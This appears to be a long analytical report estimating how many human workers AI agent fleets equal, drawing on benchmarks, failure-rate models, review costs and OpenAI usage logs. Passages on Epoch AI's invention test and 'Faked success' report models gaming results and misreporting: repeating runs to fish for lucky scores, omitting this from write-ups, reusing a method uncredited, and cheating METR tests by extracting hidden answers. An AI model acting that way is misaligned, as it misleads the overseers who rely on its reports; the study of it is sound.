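*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which involve spreadsheets, slide decks, design files and customer-support conversations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

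The experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional 47.6% of the time. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. Pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a different judge would have reversed many verdicts. When another group of experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings and called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%.

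The average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents, making it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. These ratios cover only the time and cost of generating the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time an expert would need to check the results and redo the bad ones, using GPT-5 was 1.1 to 1.4 times faster.

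At 76 cents for 6.7 hours of work, an hour costs 11 cents. At that rate, the reference fleet's daily output, worth $190 million at GPT-5's price, amounts to 210 million worker-equivalents, or 82 million after multiplying by the 39% win rate. That is more than ten times Epoch AI's median of 7 million, probably because GPT-5 produced each document in one go, without the many steps of a coding agent. Even 82 million is too high for this kind of work, because models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so the tasks GPT-5 won made up less than 39% of the hours.

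Part of the job was also already done in the instructions, which specified where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test also leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software.

Models have improved a great deal since GDPval came out. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter Import AI that the task would take a human an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks, the model cost $0.37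 to $3.14 per hour of human work, and at that rate the fleet's $190 million would pay for the work of 7.6 million to 64 million programmers. This is a single success, and no model could complete the hardest tasks in the set.

Ordinary work at a research organisation has proved harder for AI models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

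### Choosing experiments for a set problem

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these abilities on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The study separated taste from programming by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the results, and the Researcher then decided what to try next. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

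The 24 human experts used the same Coder and had the same budgets as the models. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt.

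The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to match a person's result. If a model reaches an expert's 40-hour score after 20 hours, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, as if it had matched the best expert's 40-hour score after about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task hardly changes the multiplier. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

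A multiplier of 2.3 means that a lab could get the same result from a series of experiments in less than half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that a copy of Opus 5.5 is equal to 2.3 researchers. To convert the multiplier into a headcount, we would also need to know how many such series the lab can run at once.

The supply of chips would limit how many attempts the reference fleet could run. If an attempt uses its full 40 hours, about $100 of the $282 pays for the H100 and $182 for running the models. The fleet's $190 million would pay for about a million attempts a day. But OpenAI had only about 620,000 H100-equivalents that weren't already running models, enough for 372,000 attempts a day if it stopped all its other training. The attempts are also very small experiments by a leading lab's standards. One test on a thousand chips for a day uses as much chip time as 600 TasteVal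 attempts.

The choice of measure also affects how fast the AI workforce seems to grow. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months (a 16-fold increase per year). The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months (a 1.8-fold increase per year). The rates likely differ because scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the same score many hours sooner.

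The people who made the best human attempts were more careful about chance than Claude Fable 5.1, which had a multiplier of about 1.7. They began by measuring how much results varied when they changed nothing, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had invented anything. An AI reviewer examined 540 final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most of those from successful attempts combined published methods or altered one of them. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined several and 8% changed a component. So a researcher could do very well on TasteVal without having an original idea. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to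 improve a fixed training score, the models differed widely in skill, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way to train a language model further after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents knew the baseline they had to beat, but they had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

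GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the chip time of a TasteVal attempt. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use, each run would cost $7,500. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after comparing the methods at similar training times and excluding gains from breaking the task's rules. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had learned before the task. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

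Both models had reported better results than these. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of having AI do it.

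Newer models had probably read about SDPO in training, so they had less to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out a known idea well.

These results cover a single successful, published invention. Most human researchers who spent 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a new training method wouldn't match it either. The models fell far short of a good result, but the test doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher given the same week and the same chips.

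### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model that works with tables no longer resemble what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each, with $3,000 of model use, money for GPUs and full access to the web.

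The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and they started with hypotheses much like the authors'. But they abandoned their ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. After a few signals failed, the other agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

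Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

At $1,500 per project, the reference fleet could run 127,000 projects a day. The original authors spent months on their questions. If each project counts as 60 days of one person's work, the fleet equals 7.6 million researchers, but neither of the papers the agents wrote was good enough to accept.

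Two papers are a small sample, and even if agents succeeded half the time, they would fail on both a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways.

AI-written papers have sometimes passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence of research ability than it seems. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also reports failures. Three of its four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper broke down before the end, and a new venue that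 required AI first authors accepted the paper from the fourth.

### Why a model can match experts and still fail

Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, did well in TasteVal. As the Researcher, it had a compute multiplier of 0.84, not far behind the best expert on each task. The two results must differ largely because the model had to do different things in each test.

| Test | What people decided in advance | How they judged the result | What the AI had to work with |
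|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | The task, the data and the format | Blind comparison with a professional's work | Reference files and full instructions |
| TasteVal | The problem and the measure of success | Score on hidden data, with practice scores along the way | A coding agent and 40 hours on one H100 |
| Epoch AI's invention test | The kind of method and the baseline to beat | Improvement compared with a human invention | 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet |
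| Kirgis and colleagues | The research question | Review by the question's original authors | Six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and the internet |

Help with programming doesn't explain the difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the TasteVal tasks alone, writing its own code, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as with the Coder. Engineering was also the part that went well in the projects that the authors rejected.

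Having a clear score matters more. On four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the practice scores and the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had seen their own scores. Still, a score shows when an idea has failed, and the agents that wrote the rejected papers had to work that out without one.

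The agents in Epoch AI's test had a score, but that wasn't enough. They used it to pick out lucky runs, and they also needed an idea that wasn't already in the literature. TasteVal rewards good choices among known methods, and on that kind of work the best models now match or beat experts at about a thirtieth of the cost.

GDPval therefore supports counting AI as workers on set tasks. TasteVal supports counting it as something closer to a researcher, because the model plans its own experiments and interprets the results. But someone else has chosen the problem and defined success, which a researcher-equivalent would also have to do. The two more open-ended tests come closest to requiring this, and the AI failed both.

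In all four tests, people chose the question. Anthropic has a separate benchmark, also called TASTE, that tests judgement about which research is worth doing. Each of its 92 items is a pair of proposals for AI safety experiments, and the task is to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Models did worse, but unlike the researchers, they had no chance to discuss and revise their judgements. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have led to a better result.

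### From tasks to jobs

Even if AI matched people on most of the tasks in a job, we couldn't count it as that many employees. The tasks left to people limit total output, just as they limit how far AI can speed up a research project. If AI instantly does a share a of a job's hours, output per person rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − a)

At 90%, that is tenfold, regardless of the fleet's size. The table applies this to the roughly 10,000 people at the leading labs and treats them all as researchers. It assumes 300,000 tokens per human-hour, which makes the reference fleet equivalent to 7.9 million workers.

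| Share of hours AI can do | Output per person | AI worker-equivalents that 10,000 people can use | Share of the reference fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 times | 90,000 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 100 times | 990,000 | 12.5% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 10 million | 126% |

If AI did 90% of the hours, the labs could use only 90,000 of the 7.9 million workers. To keep all 7.9 million busy, each person would have to spend no more than 36 seconds on what used to be a full day's work.

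The table also shows why the ceiling may not last. Going from 50% to 90% automation raises output fivefold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold, so the last few tasks to be automated matter most. A small error in forecasting the share of work that AI can't do will therefore produce a large error in the estimated number of AI workers a lab can use.

Nobody has measured that share well. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but the ratings are its own judgements and don't measure how many hours each task takes. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in some of its work. If people made 5% of the decisions and these took 5% of the hours, the ceiling would be 20-fold. But people probably keep the difficult decisions,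 which may take much more than 5% of the time.

Labs can also reorganise the work so that it needs less human time. Suppose a researcher spends an hour choosing each experiment and nine hours running it. If AI takes over the nine hours, the researcher's output can rise up to tenfold. If the researcher instead spends an hour setting a goal and lets the AI choose and run a hundred experiments, that hour covers what used to take 1,000 hours. The maximum gain is then 1,000-fold, even though the researcher still sets the goal.

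TasteVal suggests that models can already be trusted to choose experiments when the goal has a reliable score. Without one, as the rejected papers show, an agent may run hundreds of competent experiments in support of a poor idea, leaving the researcher with little reason to rely on the results.

OpenAI shows signs of this kind of change. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as staff used Codex more. They also had more computing power, so the rise can't all be credited to AI. The article also warns that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

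People may also spend the time they save on improving the work AI can't yet fully do, as one commenter on Import AI expects. A researcher who once chose a problem in an afternoon might spend a week on it and choose a much better one. The formula would hardly show any increase in that researcher's output, because it measures the amount of work finished, not its value.

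## Failed attempts, retries and the cost of checking

The formula W = T × p / (8 × k) treats wasted tokens as the only loss from a failed attempt. But the two rejected AI papers also took up reviewers' time, because they had to be read closely to find out what was wrong. A model's success rate, p, also falls as tasks get longer, so the number of workers in the reference fleet depends on how much work a lab hands over at once, how often it retries and who checks the results.

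### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its chance of still being on track then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% time horizon as its half-life. For a task of length L and a 50% time horizon of H, the chance of success is:

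p = 0.5^(L/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord explains this by describing a long task as a series of steps, where failing any one of them ruins the attempt. If he is right, agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

Ord's model predicts that the length of task an agent can do 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% time horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. Its 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord wrote, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he made no formal comparison.

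Controlled tests partly support the model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, the best-fitting curve was one in which the success rate falls by the same proportion with each added step. In the other eight, the success rate held up until the task reached a critical length and then collapsed.

METR's software tasks fit Ord's model less well. In the model, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a ratio of 4 to 6. METR's figures for GPT-5, cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), are 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14 and a half hours and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 14.

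METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is five times the first estimate of the 80% horizon.

### A failure rate that seems to fall

These gaps suggest that agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and less often on long ones. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, allows for this with one more number, κ:

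p = 0.5^((L/H)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is lower, the risk of failure appears to decline as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and got a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as its horizon, an agent would succeed once in 256 tries under Ord's model, once in 90 if κ is 0.9, and once in 11 if κ is 0.6.

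METR's own curve (2026) gives an even higher chance of success, 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β). GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, so about one try in six succeeds at eight times the horizon. Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably isn't constant.

Zhao shows that neither curve can establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a 25% chance of getting through each hour of a hard task and a 75% chance for each hour of an easy one. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 5% of eight-hour tasks. The eight-hour success rate is about 13 times what Ord's formula predicts, and nearly all of those successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.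 Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of calculations with either 24 or 48 steps, the first 24 of which were identical. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The same steps were harder in a longer task, mostly because the lists of numbers in the prompt were longer.

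Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value. The error rate fell back to that of a short task. The tasks were artificial sums rather than agent work, but the result supports splitting long jobs into pieces, as long as someone makes sure each piece starts from a correct result.

### Whole tasks or one-hour pieces

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and uses 500,000 tokens per human-hour. If no attempts failed, the reference fleet would equal 4.75 million workers. Now suppose the work comes in eight-hour tasks and Ord's formula holds.

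A lab could cut each task into eight one-hour pieces, check every result and retry the failures. Each piece would take two tries on average, so a finished task would use 8 million tokens instead of 4 million, and the fleet would equal about 2.4 million workers. If the lab instead had the model attempt the whole task and checked only the final result, one try in 256 would succeed. A finished task would use just over a billion tokens, and the fleet would equal about 19,000 workers.

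| Length of each piece | Chance of success | Checks per finished eight-hour task | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 38 | 4.0 million |
| 1 hour | 50% | 16 | 2.4 million |
| 2 hours | 25% | 16 | 1.2 million |
| 4 hours | 6% | 32 | 297,000 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 256 | 19,000 |

In this model, smaller pieces always save tokens, but very small ones need more checks. The 15-minute row is probably too optimistic. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. If pieces behave like separate tasks, cutting half an hour of work into 2-minute pieces would give the AI fifteen chances to fail instead of one, and each piece would not be much easier than the whole.

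Some work also can't be divided in advance. METR designs its tasks so that nobody can trivially split them, and gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

The worker count for whole tasks is extremely sensitive to the time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if METR's human task times were off by as much as people's times differ from one another, the true horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter. In the example, the fleet would then equal 14 to 426,000 workers on whole eight-hour tasks, but 960,000 to 3.5 million on one-hour pieces. Errors are most likely for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

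The table's numbers all assume that checking uses no resources and makes no mistakes, that attempts are independent, and that a failure uses as many tokens as a success. The last assumption may overstate the tokens used by failures. If the agent noticed every failure immediately and stopped, the average attempt at an eight-hour task would get through 1.4 hours' worth of work, and the fleet would equal about 103,000 workers on whole tasks instead of 19,000. But an agent can also keep using tokens long after a fatal mistake.

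### Tasks that fail every time

A retry helps only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of going differently. GPT-5 succeeds on about half of METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5 solves about a third of them every time, fails another third every time, and gets different results from run to run on the remaining third.

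Other models' results are similarly consistent. When METR ran a model several times on the same task, all the runs agreed in 83% of cases, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. If the runs had been independent, they would all have agreed in about 60% of cases.

The next table shows how this changes the example. In every row, the model succeeds on half of its first attempts at one-hour tasks, and the lab gives up on a task after four failures. In the middle row, the model has a 50% chance of success on each try at the tasks where its results vary.

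| How the successes are spread | Solved within four tries | Worker-equivalents, one try each | Worker-equivalents, up to four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even chance on every task | 94% | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| A third always, a third never, a third varying | 65% | 2.4 million | 1.3 million |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 2.4 million | 950,000 |

If half the tasks are impossible for the model, retries on those tasks will fail and use tokens that could have gone to new tasks. A lab with plenty of other work would do better to try each task once and hand the failures to a person.

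Impossible pieces are a greater problem when they are parts of one project. If the model can't do a third of one-hour pieces, and these are scattered at random, only 4% of eight-piece projects contain none. The model could finish only those projects alone, however many tokens the lab had. If half the pieces are impossible, the share falls to one in 256, which is also the success rate in Ord's model for attempting the whole task at once. The hard pieces are probably concentrated in some projects, so the share with none might be higher.

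A person could do the hard pieces, but those are a third of the work, so total output would be limited to three times what that person could produce alone.

### How much work one reviewer can support

The calculations so far have not included time for checking. Suppose a person must review every attempt, and each review takes 10% of the time that person would need to do the task. At a 50% success rate, each finished hour of work requires two six-minute reviews on average. One full-time reviewer can therefore support the output of at most five workers, however many tokens are available.

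If a share p of attempts succeed and reviewing each one takes a share r of the task's human time, one reviewer can support p / r workers. With a 50% success rate and a 10% review share, the limit is five workers. A 90% success rate would raise it to nine, and cutting review to 1% of the task's time would instead raise it to 50. Once the lab reaches the limit, faster review is worth far more to it than extra tokens.

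If all of the roughly 10,000 people at the leading labs did nothing but review at the 10% rate, they could support 50,000 worker-equivalents. Those worker-equivalents would take 400 billion tokens a day, about 2% of the reference fleet's output. To use the whole fleet on one-hour pieces, the labs would need 475,000 reviewers.

Once the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) falls below the review time as a fraction of the time a person needs for the task (r), the person would finish sooner by doing the task alone. If the AI attempts a whole eight-hour task at once, the reviewer would spend 48 minutes on each of 256 attempts, or about 26 working days in total, to get one day's work.

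The 10% figure is an assumption, and it may be low for professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval test, graders' comparisons took at least 15% of the time professionals had spent on the tasks, although each comparison covered more than one version of the work.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they accept every correct piece but also let through one wrong piece in ten. At a 50% success rate, 9% of the accepted one-hour pieces are wrong, and only 47% of eight-piece projects are free of hidden errors. If the same reviewers checked 256 whole eight-hour attempts instead, they would accept one good result and about 25 bad ones. To find a rare success among many failures, a lab needs a check whose error rate is lower than the model's success rate.

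### Work that checks itself

In some fields, checking an AI's work takes people little time and almost never gives the wrong result. A mathematician can have an AI write a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer program verifies step by step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but that takes no longer for a thousand-page proof than for a ten-page one. If one attempt in 256 succeeded, the program could discard the other 255, and the lab would have lost only tokens on them, not researchers' time.

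Good software tests come close to this, but they check only for the faults their writers thought of. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of by an automatic test. A success rate measured by tests may therefore be too high for code that someone has to maintain.

Research judgement is at the other extreme, because it might take months of experiments to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. Checking can therefore take more work than making the original decision. METR added open-ended tasks of this kind to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's researchers scored the tests. The researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom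 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A forecaster can't calculate the cost of retries from a result like that, because the success rate might be one in a hundred or zero. METR's researchers would have to read many more designs to find out which.

### Faked success

Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

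METR believes test prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured with one set-up may not hold for another.

Cheating does the most damage where honest success is rare, because a lab that retries until something passes will also accept results that passed by cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its runs and every cheat passes the check. If the model honestly succeeds in half its attempts at one-hour pieces, about 2% of the passing results are fake. If it honestly succeeds in one attempt out of 256 at an eight-hour task, more than two thirds of the passing results are fake.

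Real checks would catch some of this. But a forecaster who counts passes as finished work will overestimate p, and a lab that can't trust its tests has to send more results to human reviewers.

### The case for expecting failure to matter less

Cheap attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a single attempt costs 3% of a person's pay, as the reply to Ord's cost estimates suggested, a lab could try about 33 times before the model cost more than the person. By Ord's formula, this makes it worth attempting tasks up to five times as long as the model's horizon, provided that checks cost almost nothing and failures are independent. A mathematics problem with a proof checker fits these conditions much better than a research project does.

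Time horizons are also lengthening fast. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from one hour to eight within 11 months.

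A model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 87% of eight-hour tasks by Ord's formula, and on about 78% by a METR curve with GPT-5's slope. If token use per human-hour stayed at 500,000, the reference fleet would equal 3.7 million to 4.1 million workers on whole eight-hour tasks, instead of 19,000, and splitting a day's work into shorter tasks would gain little.

Even a model with a 40-hour horizon would rarely complete a much longer project in a single attempt. Three months of one person's work is about 480 hours, or twelve times that horizon, and by Ord's formula the model would succeed about once in 4,100 tries. A lab would still have to divide such a project into pieces of a week or less and check them. If review takes 10% as long as the work, checking a week's work takes half a day.

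Benchmark horizons may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal OpenAI and Google data on how staff use AI. At 80% success, METR-based estimates of the horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-based estimates from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But if the true horizon were 33 times shorter, a task with an estimated 80% chance of success would have about a one in five chance on a curve with GPT-5's slope, and a one in 1,600 chance by Ord's formula.

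The most important reply is that AI can do some of the checking. Suppose each task takes one hour, half of all attempts succeed, and a human reviewer spends 10% of the task's time on each attempt they review. Without AI review, that person could support five workers. If an AI reviewer first discarded nine out of ten failures and passed on all the good attempts, the person could support nine. A perfect AI reviewer would raise this only to ten, because the person would still review each finished piece once.

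For each human reviewer to support more workers, people would have to stop reading every accepted piece. If the AI reviewer were perfect and a person read only one accepted piece in ten, each human reviewer could support 100 workers. The lab would then depend on the AI reviewer for the other nine pieces, and an AI reviewer built on the same model as the worker might miss the same mistakes.

AI reviewers have already been useful for research, since they anticipated many of the human reviewers' objections to the two rejected papers. But in METR's update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So far, AI checking looks most dependable for code and mathematics, where checking already took little effort, and least dependable for the judgements that take up most of a human reviewer's time.

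## Agent hours recorded in real use

An AI company can log how many hours its agents run each day, even if no one checks their output. The simplest way to convert these hours into workers is to count each one as an hour of human work. Eight hours of running, or one agent-workday, then equals one worker-equivalent. This method doesn't require a thought rate or a token count.

Measured by running time, the reference fleet equals about 12 million workers. An agent that writes continuously at the standard speed of 54 tokens a second produces about 1.6 million tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would last for 12.2 million agent-workdays. At the ultrafast speed of 750 tokens a second, they would last for only 880,000. The fleet's output is the same at both speeds, but slower agents take longer to produce it and so count as more workers. Waiting also raises the count. If every agent spent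 half its time waiting for programs to finish, it would use half as many tokens an hour, and the fleet could supply 24 million agent-workdays.

### OpenAI's research staff

The most detailed figures on real use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours per person per day, equivalent to each member of staff having one agent running day and night, or three during office hours. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

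OpenAI also valued these agents' tokens at its API prices. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures miss some usage because staff keep changing their tools.

### What counts as running

OpenAI doesn't define the running time behind the 3.1, but its economists had defined a similar measure a few months earlier in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the use of OpenAI's Codex agent. They added up the time Codex spent responding to each user message, including pauses of up to 30 minutes but dropping longer ones, which often mean that the agent is waiting for the user. Parallel agents each count in full, so one person can accumulate more than 24 agent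 hours in a day.

Suppose an agent edits code for ten minutes, waits 25 minutes for tests to finish and edits for another five. It then starts a training run, gets no output for three hours, and spends five minutes reading the results. The job takes three hours and 45 minutes, but only 45 minutes count as running, and 25 of those are spent waiting for the tests.

The 30-minute rule can also record many agent hours for little work. An agent that checks on a training run every 20 minutes for eight hours would log a full agent-workday if it did so within a single response. A person who needed two minutes for each check would spend about 48 minutes on the same job. OpenAI singles out monitoring runs as one of the uses that grew notably between January and August.

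It's also unclear whether the 3.1 includes the hours of subagents, the extra copies that an agent starts to handle parts of a job. OpenAI doesn't specify this, though it does include subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher has running at once. If an agent hands work to four subagents and waits an hour for them, the logged time could be one hour or five.

Use also varies widely between employees. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, less than a third of an agent-workday. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, or nearly nine agent-workdays. Few employees' use is therefore close to the average for the whole organisation.

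### One day's use at three exchange rates

The August figures include both money and running time, so they allow a direct comparison of the exchange rates. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, $600 buys 60 million tokens.

| Exchange rate | What counts as one worker's day | Workers per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Thought rate, 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 250 |
| Tokens per completed task, GPT-5 | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 7.5 to 75 |
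| Clock | Eight hours of running | 3.1 |

The first two rows use the median researcher's spending, while the third is an average for the organisation. Heavy users raise the average above the median. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% at least $600, average spending was at least $940. Using $940 would raise the first two results to about 390 workers and 12 to 118, so comparing medians with an average makes the gap look smaller than it is.

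The token price matters more. Agents mostly re-read cached text, which costs far less than $10 per million tokens. At an average of $1 per million, roughly what SemiAnalysis paid for its analysts' work, $600 would buy 600 million tokens. The thought rate would then give 2,500 workers per researcher, and the task rate would give 75 to 750.

But a thought rate should apply only to the tokens a model writes, and the running time limits how many it can write. Agents running one at a time would have to write about 670 tokens a second to produce 60 million in 25 hours, which is 12 times the standard speed of 54 a second. At the standard speed, they could write at most 4.8 million tokens, worth $48. Most of the $600 must therefore have paid for something else, probably re-reading, though faster service, more expensive models or subagents missing from the log could account for part of it.

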